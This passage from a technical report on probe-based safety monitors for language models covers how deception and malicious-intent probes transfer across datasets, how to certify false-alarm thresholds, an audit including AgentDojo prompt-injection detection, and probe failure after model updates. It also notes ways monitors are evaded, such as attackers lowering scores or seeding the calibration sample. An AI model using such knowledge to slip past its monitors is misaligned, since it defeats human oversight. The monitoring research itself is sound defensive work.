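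Their best evidence is that a probe fitted to six datasets did substantially worse on the seventh than a probe fitted to the seventh itself, and so did the best weighted combination of the six separate probes. This can happen even when a single probe could do well on every dataset. Suppose a model marks correct biology answers with +1 and wrong ones with −1 in the first entry of its activation, does the same for maths answers in the second entry, and leaves the other entry at 0. A probe with weights (1, 1) classifies both subjects correctly, so the joint error is 0. But the biology probe (1, 0) gives every maths answer a score of 0, and all of these probes would fail on a third subject that uses a third entry. A model with thousands of dimensions can have many such entries.

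Azizian and colleagues also review more encouraging results. Azaria and Mitchell (2023) found that probes trained on facts about several subjects could predict whether statements about another subject were true. Levinstein and Herrmann (2024) repeated that experiment and found that accuracy fell by roughly 20% when they introduced negations. Marks and Tegmark (2024) reported that including negated statements in the training data helped, though performance on other datasets remained below the best achievable. Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that probes carried over between similar reasoning datasets but not to a different type of reasoning. Much of the disagreement seems to be about how different a dataset must be to count as a fair test. The evidence is stronger for directions that work across a family of similar tasks than for a single direction for truth in general.

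Malicious intent may have a more widely shared direction. David and Fomin computed the average difference between malicious and harmless activations over all but one source of attacks, then tested whether that direction separated the remaining attacks from harmless prompts. The AUROC was 0.93 on a Llama model and 0.96 on a Qwen model. On a Gemma model it was 0.74, and the directions from separate sources had an average cosine similarity of 0.18. When David and Fomin added a sentence after the prompt asking the model to classify it, and read the activation after that sentence, the AUROC rose to about 0.93 and the cosine similarity to 0.90. Whether a shared direction appears can therefore depend on where one reads the activation. The harmless prompts all came from one pool, so this experiment tests generalisation to new attacks more than to new harmless prompts.

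### Moving further from the training data

In *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) varied the distance between training and test data in steps. They trained over 2,000 probes, each on 1,800 examples, to predict how reliable a model's answers were. For the score, they ranked answers by predicted uncertainty, discarded the most uncertain first and measured how correct the remaining ones were. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one 0. The table gives results on Llama 3.1 8B for a small neural network probe trained on middle-layer activations, and for a baseline that needs no training and uses the probability the model assigned to its own answer.

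| Training data | Probe, short answers | Answer probability, short answers | Probe, long answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same dataset | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.32 |
| Nine other datasets, from the same and other tasks | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.03 |
| One other dataset, same task | 0.26 | 0.57 | 0.07 |
| Several datasets, different task | 0.35 | 0.57 | 0.12 |
| One dataset, different task | 0.32 | 0.57 | 0.04 |

The probe beat the baseline on short answers only when it was trained and tested on the same dataset. On long answers the baseline was no better than chance either. The differences among the last three rows may be partly noise, since they come from a single random seed.

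Linear probes can transfer to a different task about as well as the network. On a smaller set of tests, averaged over Llama and Gemma, a linear probe fitted by gradient descent scored 0.26 on a different task and the network scored 0.25. A linear probe solved exactly, without a penalty, scored 0.05. Extra training examples did not reliably help. On Llama, the network's score on a different task was 0.30 with the original number of examples, 0.17 with twice as many and 0.32 with four times as many. This fits the theory, because a larger source sample reduces neither the divergence nor the joint error.

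Stacey and colleagues also tested what happens when the label changes but the text does not, by measuring correctness with both an automatic score for factual consistency and GPT-5 as a judge. On long answers to medical questions, a probe trained on the judge's verdicts scored 0.69 when evaluated against those verdicts and −0.08 when evaluated against the consistency score. All the examples came from the same dataset and the two distributions of activations are identical, so the divergence is 0 and any failure must come from the joint error. Deception probes could face the same problem if two teams draw the line between evasive and deceptive answers differently.

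### Remedies and their assumptions

The easiest remedy is to read the activations somewhere else. In Stacey and colleagues' smaller set of tests, the network's score on a different task rose from −0.05 to 0.25 when they used a middle layer instead of the last one. Averaging over all the tokens of the answer scored 0.25 and reading only the final token 0.09. This needs no target data, but it assumes that the new texts are similar enough in length, since averaging failed badly on Gemini's long prompts. On the training distribution the differences were only 0.06 between the layers and 0.01 between the token choices, so an engineer who looked only at ordinary held-out scores would hardly notice them. She should leave out whole datasets when she compares designs. (For image classifiers, Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry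 Markers*, found geometric measures of the training features that predicted transfer better than accuracy did. Whether similar measures work for probes on language models is an open question.)

Another remedy is to append a fixed text to the user's prompt, read the activation at its end, and then discard the text so that it does not affect the reply. David and colleagues did this with a neutral text of about 30 tokens. Typing errors then reduced detection by 0.6 points instead of 12, and accuracy in the leave-one-dataset-out test rose from 77.5% to 81.5%.

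David and Fomin tested how the content of the appended text affects probes on nine collections of malicious prompts, leaving each collection out of the training data in turn. Appending a request to classify the input as malicious or benign raised the mean AUROC by 3.8 points on Llama and 3.2 on Gemma, but by only 0.6 on Qwen, whose probes already did well. Asking for a classification into "A" or "B", without defining either, raised AUROC about as much. An irrelevant sentence about the ocean had almost no effect on Llama.

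At a false positive rate of 1%, the wording mattered more. On Llama, naming the real classes raised detection from 31% to 51% on average, while the "A" or "B" version lowered it by 8 points. The method needs no target labels, but it does need harmless examples to set the threshold for a 1% false positive rate. It also assumes that the request brings out the same distinction on new attacks as on old ones. All the benchmarks were chat-style prompts, so the results may not extend to other formats, such as records of tool use.

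Yoo and Skapars tried to find the transferable components without target labels. For each of the 100 components, they gave a language model the eight role-play examples with the highest values and the eight with the lowest, and asked it to describe the contrast and rate from 1 to 10 how well that contrast would generalise. No component scored above 6. They did this twice, kept the 19 components that scored 6 both times, and refitted the probe on those. The AUROC on the trader's report rose from 0.706 to 0.881, which is 78% of the gain from searching with target labels. On sandbagging it rose only from 0.606 to 0.662, which is 25% of the corresponding gain.

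Some evidence suggests that the ratings picked out the right components. Five components had appeared in the label-based search for more than one target, and three of them were among the 19. If the 19 had been chosen at random, three or more matches would occur about 5% of the time. The method assumes that deception in the target resembles a contrast someone can already describe from the source examples. So far the evidence comes from one model, one layer and one source dataset, and Yoo and Skapars chose that layer because earlier work had found the best transfer between datasets there.

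A monitor can also rely less on the probe when an example looks unlike the training data. Stacey and colleagues ranked each new example by its distance from the training activations. They weighted the probe and the answer probability equally for the closest examples, then gradually reduced the probe's weight, to zero from the halfway rank onwards. With training data from nine other datasets, the combination scored 0.61 on Llama's short answers, compared with 0.46 for the probe and 0.57 for the answer probability. On Gemma it scored 0.61, slightly below the answer probability's 0.64. In the three harder settings it matched the answer probability exactly, so its gain over the probe came from ignoring the probe. The method assumes that an untrained signal works on the target data. It fails on long answers, where the answer probability is no better than chance, and a deception monitor would need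 a comparable untrained signal.

Unlabelled target text can be used to reduce the divergence directly, by training features on which a classifier cannot tell source from target. *Connecting sufficient conditions for domain adaptation* (2022) recounts how the link between the divergence and that classification task led to these adversarial methods. However, they can raise the joint error. Suppose half the source answers and a tenth of the target answers are deceptive, and the new features have the same distribution on both. Every probe then flags the same share of each, so its source and target errors must add up to at least 40%. *Joint Contrastive Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2020) cites a measurement in which the joint error was much higher on adversarially trained image features than on ordinary pretrained ones. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) also warns that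 a lower divergence may not be enough if no classifier does well on both samples. Another method, giving more weight to the source examples that resemble the target, needs the two datasets to overlap, and they hardly do if a hyperplane separates them.

The remedy with the weakest assumptions is to label some target examples. Ben-David and colleagues analyse a classifier that minimises α times its error on the target sample plus (1 − α) times its error on the source sample. On the full distributions, this weighted error differs from the target error by at most (1 − α)(½ divergence + joint error). If half the divergence plus the joint error is 0.2 and α is 0.5, the difference is at most 0.1. Raising α reduces this limit but makes the fit depend more on the few target examples. They show how to choose α from the divergence, the two sample sizes and the richness of the set of classifiers. The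 resulting bound is never looser than the bound for target examples alone.

If a hyperplane separates the datasets, half the divergence is close to 1 and this theory gives little reason to use the source data. Source data can still help in practice, as it did when McKenzie and colleagues combined synthetic source data with a few target examples. The engineer should keep some of her target labels out of the fit, because she can then use Hoeffding's inequality to bound the target error, whatever the divergence and the joint error are.

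## Setting an alarm threshold with a guarantee

A bound on a probe's overall error limits the false positive rate only loosely, and a high AUROC does not limit it at a given threshold. An operator can still set a threshold with a guarantee about false alarms if they have enough independent harmless cases from the traffic the probe will monitor. The guarantee requires no assumptions about the activations or the margin.

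### Accuracy, base rates and alarms

Suppose the engineer has shown that her probe's true error is at most 2% on data that are half harmful. All the errors could be false alarms on the harmless half, so the false positive rate could be as high as 4%, or 40,000 alarms per million harmless requests.

AUROC averages over all thresholds, including many that no operator would use. Suppose 5% of harmless cases score above every harmful case and the other 95% score below every harmful case. The AUROC is 0.95, but the monitor detects no harmful cases at any false positive rate below 5%. If instead 70% of harmful cases score above every harmless case and the other 30% score below every harmless case, the AUROC is only 0.70, but the monitor can detect 70% of harmful cases with no false alarms.

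The rarer harmful requests are, the smaller the share of alarms that are correct. If one request in 10,000 is harmful and the monitor detects 70% of harmful requests at a false positive rate of 1%, a million requests produce 70 correct alarms and 9,999 false ones, so only about 0.7% of the alarms are correct. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives an example of a base rate this low, estimating that around 0.01% of messages to ChatGPT show possible signs of psychosis or mania.

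If a share π of requests is harmful, the detection rate is s and the false positive rate is q, the share of alarms that are correct is

πs / (πs + (1 − π)q).

For at least half the alarms to be correct, the ratio of the detection rate to the false positive rate, s/q, must be at least (1 − π)/π, where π is the base rate. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), which is about predicting violent crime, gives the example of a 1% base rate, where the ratio must be at least 99. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, the ratio must be at least 9,999, so a monitor that detects 70% of harmful requests needs a false positive rate of 0.007% or less.

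Improving detection hardly raises the share of alarms that are correct. In the example, raising detection from 70% to 100% lifts that share from 0.7% to 1.0%, while cutting the false positive rate from 1% to 0.1% lifts it to 6.5%. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made the same point about software that looks for break-ins in computer logs. He assumed that two log records in 100,000 came from an intrusion. With one false alarm per 100,000 harmless records, 66% of alarms would be correct at perfect detection and 58% at 70% detection. He also cited studies of power stations and paper mills, which suggest that most operators have stopped trusting an alarm by the time half its alerts are false. A probe that only forwards cases to a second classifier can have a higher false positive rate, but the combined system still needs a low one.

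### A threshold from harmless cases

Suppose no more than 5% of harmless cases should raise an alarm. If we pick the lowest threshold that meets this limit on validation data, the true false positive rate can still exceed 5%. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, simulated this method on 1,000 datasets of 1,000 examples each, about half of them harmless. Around half of the resulting thresholds had a true false positive rate above 5%, because chance makes the estimated threshold too low about as often as too high. Cross-validation did no better. Kramár and colleagues chose their thresholds by minimising a weighted sum of false alarms and misses on validation data, which does not enforce a limit on false alarms.

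To get a guarantee, the engineer has to leave some room for bad luck. Tong and colleagues' method takes three steps:

1. She freezes the probe, including the rule that combines its token scores.
2. She scores m independent harmless cases that played no part in fitting or choosing the probe.
3. She sets the threshold at the rth-highest of these scores and raises an alarm only when a new score is strictly higher.

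The choice of r depends on the limit α for the false positive rate and the accepted probability of failure δ. Let t be the score that exactly a share α of harmless traffic exceeds. The threshold is too low only if it falls below t, and that happens only if fewer than r of the m cases score above t. Each case does so independently with probability α. The probability that the false positive rate exceeds the limit is therefore

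Σⱼ₌₀^{r−1} binom(m, j) αʲ(1 − α)ᵐ⁻ʲ.

She picks the largest r for which this is at most δ. The dimension of the activations, the method of fitting and the shape of the score distribution do not appear in the formula. (If many harmless cases have exactly the same score, there may be no such t, but the requirement of a strictly higher score then makes the guarantee conservative.)

The highest threshold of this kind is the top score (r = 1). It fails only if all m cases fall below t, which has probability (1 − α)ᵐ, so the engineer needs at least ln δ / ln(1 − α) cases. At 95% confidence, the minimum is as follows.

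| Limit on the false positive rate | Harmless cases needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.007% | about 43,000 |

Tong and colleagues give 45 for the 10% limit, apparently because they swapped two of their examples. Certifying a limit of 1% with Hoeffding's inequality would take about 15,000 cases, even if none raised an alarm. Raising the confidence level adds fewer cases than lowering the limit does. At 99.9% confidence, a limit of 1% needs 688 cases.

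With the minimum number of cases, the threshold is usually much higher than necessary, so the monitor detects less. If the threshold is the r-th highest of m scores and there are no ties, the false positive rate averages r/(m + 1) over random draws of the sample. For a 1% limit, the minimum of 299 cases gives an average rate of 0.33%. With 1,000 cases, the engineer can use the fifth-highest score, for an average of 0.50%, and with 10,000, the 84th-highest, for an average of 0.84%.

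Labelling may be less of an obstacle than these numbers suggest. If the engineer draws her cases at random from all traffic without labelling them, the method limits the alarm rate on all traffic. The false positive rate is then at most 1/(1 − π) times that limit, a negligible increase when one request in 10,000 is harmful. However, a sample of 2,995 requests has a 26% chance of containing at least one harmful request, whose score could push the threshold too high to detect similar ones. A larger sample and a lower rank reduce this problem.

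### Guarantees that hold on average

Conformal prediction is a related method with a weaker guarantee. It compares a new score s with the scores s₁, …, sₘ of the harmless calibration cases and computes

p = (1 + number of sᵢ at or above s) / (m + 1).

The monitor raises an alarm when p is at most α. A harmless new case is exchangeable with the calibration cases if every ordering of the m + 1 cases is equally likely. Its score is then equally likely to have any rank, so the probability of a false alarm is at most α. Exchangeability is a weaker assumption than the one behind the order-statistic guarantee, because independent draws from one distribution are always exchangeable but the reverse is not always true.

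However, that probability is an average over possible calibration samples, and an operator has only one. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) states that for independent cases without ties, the rate for a particular calibration sample follows a Beta distribution. With 2,000 calibration cases and α = 1%, the conformal threshold is the 20th-highest score, and the true rate exceeds 1% for about 47% of calibration samples. Using the 13th-highest score instead reduces that share to at most 5%. *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (2012) makes this kind of correction with the same binomial calculation as the order-statistic method.

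*ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) applied conformal prediction to phishing and spam filters. It scored emails with three language models rather than probes, and calibrated on 2,000 legitimate emails with a target rate of 1%.

| Scorer | Distinct scores | False positives, validation threshold | Detection, validation threshold | False positives, conformal | Detection, conformal |
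|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, fine-tuned | 1,176 | 0.8% | 99.6% | 0.6% | 99.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11 | 4.0% | 93.8% | 0.8% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10 | 1.5% | 88.7% | 0.1% | 56.4% |

Conformal calibration kept all three false positive rates below the target, but GPT-4o lost a third of its detections. It returned only ten different scores, so the nearest threshold that met the target was much stricter than necessary. Averaging three runs per email gave 105 different scores and raised GPT-4o's detection rate under conformal calibration to 73.2%, with a false positive rate of 0.5%. Linear probes mostly avoid this problem because their scores are real numbers that rarely tie.

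The improvement for Claude may have little to do with conformal prediction. Bista and colleagues tuned the ordinary threshold on 1,705 legitimate emails. With that many emails, a false-alarm rate of 1% is very unlikely to rise to 4% on similar test emails by chance. The more likely cause is how their threshold treated tied scores.

They also repeated the BERT calibration with smaller samples. With 100 emails, the false positive rate averaged 0.6% with a standard deviation of 0.6 points, so some samples gave rates well above 1%. With 1,000 emails, the standard deviation was 0.2 points.

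In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) compared the average and high-probability guarantees on monitors that use a second model's scores to check a language model's output step by step. On mathematical problems, both methods kept false alarms within the limits. The average guarantee gave a less strict threshold and therefore more detections. They recommend the high-probability guarantee when a single violation would have serious consequences and there are enough calibration cases.

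### Scores, requests and tasks

A monitor may score an agent, meaning a model that takes a series of actions with tools, ten times during one task. If each score on a harmless task has a 5% chance of crossing the alarm threshold, and the scores are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40.1%. With 20 scores it is 64.2%. Scores within a task are rarely independent, and without that assumption the probability for ten scores can be anywhere from 5%, if all ten always cross together, to 50%, if no two ever do.

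The engineer can avoid the question by calibrating on whole tasks. She records the highest score in each harmless task and applies the order-statistic method to these maxima. The scores within a task may then depend on one another in any way, as long as the tasks are independent. For a 5% limit per task, she needs 59 harmless tasks, however many scores each contains. Schirmer and colleagues similarly count a whole output as one case and flag it if any step crosses the threshold. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) calibrates probes on robot-control models using the highest score from each successful episode.

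She also has to decide what counts as a task. If a system retries a failed request several times and a person has to review any alarm, the relevant alarm rate may be the rate over all attempts. A threshold calibrated on single attempts would then produce too many alarms.

### An audit of four monitors

Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, tested whether probes with good AUROCs could support alarms at a fixed false positive rate. (This is a separate study from RAPTOR, by Gao, Zhu and colleagues.) The audit set thresholds with the order-statistic method at 95% confidence, for limits of 5% and 10%, and then measured false alarms and detection on separate test cases. It covered four settings:

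- **High-stakes requests.** The monitor looks for the high-stakes inputs in McKenzie and colleagues' dataset.
- **Refusals.** The monitor predicts whether Llama 3.2 3B will refuse a request before it writes a word.
- **AgentDojo.** In this benchmark, a tool returns text with malicious instructions hidden in it. The monitor reads the activations of a Qwen2.5 7B agent at its next step and predicts whether the agent will carry out those instructions.
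- **ST-WebAgentBench.** An agent works in a browser on customer-management software, and the monitor predicts whether it will fail at its task.

Gao compared monitors that used only text, only activations, or both. In AgentDojo, each case consisted of ten attempts at the same task. Of the 82 test cases, 75 had at least one safe attempt and 38 had at least one in which the agent obeyed the hidden instructions, so 31 counted in both groups. A case was a false alarm if at least one of its safe attempts crossed the threshold.

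| Monitor | Harmless calibration cases | AUROC | False alarms, 5% limit | Detection, 5% limit | False alarms, 10% limit | Detection, 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes, text and activations | 69 | 0.957 | 0.7% | 64.2% | 2.3% | 74.2% |
| Refusals, text and activations | 372 | 0.935 | 2.4% | 71.9% | 9.1% | 78.2% |
| AgentDojo, last-token activation | 100 | 0.803 | 0% | 5.3% | 18.7% | 52.6% |
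| AgentDojo, average activation | 100 | 0.922 (per attempt) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 10.5% |
| ST-WebAgentBench, last-token activation | 23 | 0.874 | no threshold | no threshold | no threshold | no threshold |

None of these monitors met Gao's project-specific requirement of 80% detection at both limits. But adding activations to the text-only monitor helped in the first two settings, raising detection at the 5% limit by 26 points for high-stakes requests and 11 points for refusals.

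The high-stakes monitor probably detected less than it could have because the calibration sample was small. With 69 cases, only a threshold at the highest score could be certified for the 5% limit, and it gave a false positive rate of 0.7%. The lower threshold for the 10% limit gave a rate of 2.3% and raised detection by ten percentage points. With a larger calibration sample, a similar threshold might have been certified for the 5% limit. The refusal monitor had 372 calibration cases, so its misses at the 5% limit are due more to overlap between the two groups' scores.

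On AgentDojo, the monitor using the average activation ranked attempts well, with an AUROC of 0.922, but at the 5% limit it detected none of the 38 harmful cases. If these were independent draws, its true detection rate on such cases would be at most 7.6% with 95% confidence. The AUROC is computed over single attempts and the detection rate over whole cases, so they are not directly comparable. Still, a few safe attempts with very high scores could cause this result by raising the threshold above nearly every harmful attempt without lowering the AUROC much.

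For other AgentDojo monitors, the thresholds for the 10% limit erred in the opposite direction, allowing too many false alarms. The monitor using the last token's activation raised false alarms on 14 of 75 test cases (18.7%), and the text-only and combined monitors each raised them on 20.0%. Gao calculated that 14 or more false alarms would occur with a probability of about 0.2% if calibration and test cases were independent draws from one distribution. Gao concluded that the distributions differed, even though the model, the code and the threshold were all frozen. Another possible reason is that several cases share a user task, which would make 100 calibration cases less informative than 100 independent ones.

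ST-WebAgentBench had too few harmless cases for Gao's procedure to certify any threshold at a 10% limit on the false alarm rate. The probability that all 23 cases would score below the correct threshold is 0.9²³, or 8.9%, which is more than the accepted 5%. The strictest limit that 23 cases can certify is about 12%. The procedure therefore set no threshold and raised no false alarms, which the audit does not count as a success.

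The definition of a case also mattered. When Gao used one attempt per AgentDojo case instead of ten, the text-only monitor's detection rate at the 10% limit ranged from 5% to 94%, depending on the attempt chosen.

An experiment on refusals showed that a monitor with a higher AUROC can make a worse alarm. Gao refitted the monitor to rank cases well at false positive rates up to 10%. This lowered the AUROC from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% limit it raised detection from 77.8% to 81.1% and reduced false alarms from 8.7% to 6.7%. Gao had already seen the test results when designing this version. A similar attempt for the 5% limit lowered detection from 71.9% to 57.4%.

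The audit does not show how often probes fail as alarms, because Gao did not choose the four settings at random and both agent settings used one layer of one 7-billion-parameter model. The AgentDojo test had 38 harmful cases, below Gao's minimum of 40, so Gao labels that evidence insufficient. In the refusal data, 207 of the 969 test requests also appeared in the training data, though detection at the 5% limit was still 70.7% on the remaining 762. Gao also did not measure the cost of reviewing or blocking a case.

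### Whether activations add information

Gao also argues that a probe cannot know anything that is not already in the model's input. Let O be everything the model has read so far and A the activation it computes. For a frozen model, A = f(O) for a fixed function f. Once O is known, A is known too, so A carries no further information about the label Y:

I(Y; A | O) = 0.

Any rule h that uses the activation is also a rule that uses the text, because h(A) = h(f(O)). The best possible text classifier is therefore at least as accurate as the best possible probe. Pimentel and colleagues base their doubts about mutual information on the same fact.

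The argument is correct, but it compares a probe with an ideal text classifier that perhaps nobody can build. For the argument, a classifier that runs a copy of the monitored model and then applies the probe counts as a text classifier. Suppose a developer has secretly trained a model to give wrong answers about one topic. A person reading the questions could not tell which answers will be wrong, but this might be easy to tell from the activations. The formula still gives zero because it treats the model's weights as fixed and allows the ideal text classifier to depend on them.

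So when a probe beats a text classifier, the engineer can conclude that the probe extracts something the classifier failed to extract from the same text, but not that the probe has access to a hidden intention that no text classifier could predict. The comparison is fair only if the classifier sees everything the model saw, including instructions hidden from the user.

### Detection, subgroups and changing traffic

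The order-statistic guarantee covers only harmless cases, so it would hold even if the probe's scores were random numbers. In Schirmer and colleagues' experiments on a Mistral model, a monitor with a good external signal detected over 90% of incorrect solutions at a false alarm rate of about 30%. A monitor that used the model's own token probabilities detected around 50% at a similar rate.

To bound the detection rate, the engineer also needs harmful cases. If her monitor detects 70 of 100 independent harmful cases at a threshold she has already fixed, Hoeffding's inequality gives a true detection rate of at least 57% with 95% confidence. The robot study also tests a method that accepts a threshold only if it can bound both false alarms and misses. The method picks the accepted threshold with the most early detections, or sets none if no threshold passes. But harmful cases from a test set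 may not resemble future attacks. Attackers who learn to lower their scores reduce detection without affecting the guarantee on false alarms. Anyone who can add high-scoring messages to the calibration sample can also raise the threshold.

The false positive rate for some users may also be much higher than the overall limit. If a group accounts for 5% of harmless traffic, its rate could be 20% while the overall rate is 1%. In the AgentDojo test, the text-only monitor at the 5% limit had a false positive rate of 2.7% overall, but 14.3% on tasks in the workplace chat program Slack. It raised only two false alarms, both in Slack, so the difference is weak evidence about Slack itself. The engineer could calibrate a separate threshold for each group. To certify a 1% limit for each of ten groups, with 95% confidence that all ten limits hold at once, they would need at least 528 harmless cases per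 group.

Finally, the guarantee covers only traffic like the calibration sample. When Bista and colleagues calibrated BERT on legitimate emails from one collection and tested it on legitimate emails from another, the false positive rate was 2.1% instead of the intended 1%. They also give a general bound of α + ε on the average false positive rate, which holds if no event's probability differs by more than ε between the old and new harmless traffic. This bound helps little at low rates, since a change of ε = 1% could raise a rate of 0.1% to 1.1%.

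An operator can watch for such changes without labels, because nearly all traffic is harmless, so the overall alarm rate is close to the false positive rate. If a monitor with a certified false positive limit of 1% raises 300 alarms on 10,000 independent requests, either the harmless traffic has changed, the calibration sample was one of the few for which the guarantee fails, or attacks have increased sharply. Reviewing a random sample of the alarms would show whether attacks are the cause.

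## What happens to a probe when the model changes

Every guarantee so far covers only one feature map φ. After fine-tuning or a version change, the same text x gives a different activation φ′(x), so the distribution of the probe's inputs changes even if the texts and labels stay the same. Unlike in an ordinary distribution shift, the engineer has the advantage of being able to run the same text through both models and compare the results.

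### Rotations and offsets

Suppose the deceptive activations lie at (3, 1) and (3, −1) and the honest ones at (−3, 1) and (−3, −1). A probe with w = (1, 0) and b = 0 separates them with a margin of 3. An update then rotates every activation by 90°, so that (x, y) becomes (−y, x). The deceptive activations move to (−1, 3) and (1, 3), and the honest ones to (−1, −3) and (1, −3). The old probe gives each class one score of −1 and one of 1, so its AUROC is 0.5. A refitted probe with w = (0, 1) again has a margin of 3, and the activations have kept their lengths, so R/γ and the margin bound are unchanged.

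A smaller rotation does less damage. After a 30° rotation, the old probe's scores for the deceptive activations are 2.1 and 3.1, and it still classifies all four activations correctly.

The engineer cannot rule out such a change by checking that the model behaves as before. A language model computes its scores for the next token as Uh, where h is the last layer's activation and U is a matrix. For any invertible matrix M, a second model with activations Mh and output matrix UM⁻¹ would give the same scores. Lee and Kondor prove a converse in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), that if two models with this kind of output layer always agree, an affine map relates their last-layer activations. The probe's old weights can fail after such a map even if a refitted probe would work perfectly, as *Do Reasoning Models Enhance Embedding Models?* (2026) also notes.

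An update can also add the same amount to every score. This changes the false positive rate at a fixed threshold, but not the AUROC. Suppose harmless scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, and the threshold is 2.33 above their mean, for a false positive rate of 1%. If every score rises by 1.3, the rate becomes 15%. If every score falls by 1.3, it becomes about 0.01%, but the monitor misses more harmful cases. A given rise has a larger proportional effect when the limit on false positives is stricter. A rise of 0.5 multiplies a rate of 1% by 3.4, but a rate of 5% by only 2.5.

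### False alarms after real updates

In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) fitted probes to detect harmful prompts, set each threshold for a 1% false positive rate, and then applied the same weights and threshold to an updated model. The largest change they report came from replacing Mistral 7B's base model with its instruction-tuned version. The false positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, while the AUROC fell only from 0.917 to 0.911.

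The study covered 16 updates between publicly released models and tested two of them on a second dataset as well, for 18 comparisons. The false positive rate at least doubled in ten comparisons and fell by at least half in one, a later Mistral update, where the share of harmful prompts detected also dropped from 74% to 37%. The AUROC never changed by more than 0.006, so an engineer who checked only the AUROC would have missed all eleven failures. With a target false positive rate of 5%, the rate doubled or halved in six of the 18 comparisons.

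Eight of the ten increases came from the first nine comparisons, which mostly replaced a base model with a chat model. The other nine comparisons covered later stages of training and new releases of chat models. The two groups also differed in how the models were prompted, so these results don't show that replacing a base model with a chat model is riskier than the other updates.

A change in the average harmless score explains only some of these failures. Shire and Kim predicted the false positive rate after each update from the mean and standard deviation of the new harmless scores. The rate changed by more than a factor of 1.5 in 22 of the 63 cases in the second group, counting several layers per update. The prediction was within that factor of the actual rate in 17 of the 22, but in only nine when it used the change in the mean alone.

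Activations can move a long way without changing a probe's scores much. Shire and Kim fine-tuned one model briefly on general instructions and, separately, on safety data. They measured the average movement of harmless activations after scaling each entry by its standard deviation. The first fine-tune moved them by 29 units, but only 0.04 units along the probe's direction. The second moved them by 51 units, still almost at right angles to the probe's direction but with 2.1 units along it. It raised the false positive rate to as much as 21 times its target at the worst layer.

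### When the ranking fails too

*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) found much larger falls in AUROC. Duan studied four monitors (for harmful requests, high-stakes situations, private information and requests a model should refuse) on a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters and a Qwen model with 7 billion. Duan fitted probes at six layers with five random subsamples each, then tested the same probes, without refitting them, after up to 12 kinds of model update, which gave 2,520 results.

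| Update | Results | AUROC fell by at least 0.05 | AUROC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation | 840 | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA, merged into the model | 720 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Quantisation stores the weights with fewer bits. LoRA fine-tunes a model by training a small set of added weights, and QLoRA does the same on a quantised model. The private-information monitor was the most fragile, with a fall of at least 0.05 in 57% of results, compared with 8% for the refusal monitor.

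The 2,520 results are not all independent. The 720 LoRA results come from only six fine-tuned models, and merging the added weights into a model hardly changes what it computes. Duan's confidence interval of 40% to 47% for LoRA assumes independent results, so it is too narrow to cover what another fine-tune might do.

The choice of layer and penalty may explain part of the difference between the two studies. Shire and Kim's main results use the best layer and a tuned penalty, while Duan's are averages over six fixed layers. Across all layers, Shire and Kim found that AUROC fell by up to 0.11 with the tuned penalty and up to 0.16 with a weaker default one. With a weaker penalty, a probe relies more on low-variance directions, where a small change can move the scores a lot.

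In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) fitted probes for unsafe requests on four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, using 450 prompts. He then applied the probes unchanged to each base model's instruction-tuned version and to a distilled version, which DeepSeek had fine-tuned on reasoning written by a stronger model. The direction from the average safe activation to the average unsafe one had rotated by 17° to 35°. Yet on kinds of prompts left out of the fit, the probes' AUROC changed by −0.011 to +0.027.

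Such a rotation does little harm because, if the two classes form equally round Gaussian clouds, a probe at an angle θ to the best direction keeps a fraction cos θ of the separation between them. For the distilled Llama model, a refitted probe had an AUROC of 0.930 and the angle was 35°, which predicts an AUROC of 0.886 for the old probe, close to the measured 0.897. The old probes on all four distilled models kept slightly more separation than the angle predicted, perhaps because part of the rotation was in directions that don't affect the probes' output.

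The false alarm rate changed more than the AUROC did. At a threshold of zero, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless but alarming-sounding prompts on the base models, and 38% to 68% on the distilled ones. Tsatsos concludes that these probes can be reused, but his evidence supports this only for their ranking of prompts, so an engineer would still have to set a new threshold.

### Repairs and the labels they need

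Whether a repair needs new labels depends on what has changed and what the engineer has kept.

| Repair | What she needs | New labels for the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Reset the threshold | Harmless prompts scored on the new model | None if she kept suitable harmless prompts |
| Realign the activations | The same unlabelled prompts run through both models | None |
| Refit the probe | Labelled examples run through the new model | None if the old labels still apply; otherwise a new training set |

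Resetting the threshold leaves w and b unchanged. Shire and Kim reset it using 1,000 stored harmless prompts per model in the first nine comparisons, and the average false positive rate returned to between 0.98 and 1.02 times the target. The engineer can get a guarantee for her own threshold, rather than an average, by applying the order-statistic method to the new scores. This requires at least 299 harmless cases for a 1% limit. The stored prompts must still resemble current traffic, and the developer must not have trained the updated model on them.

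If a model update makes a probe rank inputs less accurately, resetting the probe's threshold cannot fix the ranking. After the Mistral update that caused the most false alarms, detection was 35% with a reset threshold, compared with 40% before the update.

A developer may not need to reset every probe's threshold after every model update. They can first count how many stored harmless prompts raise an alarm on the updated model. This check identified 94% of the cases in which Shire and Kim's false positive rate had doubled or halved, and correctly indicated no such change in 89% of the others. A rule based on falls in AUROC identified 2% of the cases with such a change.

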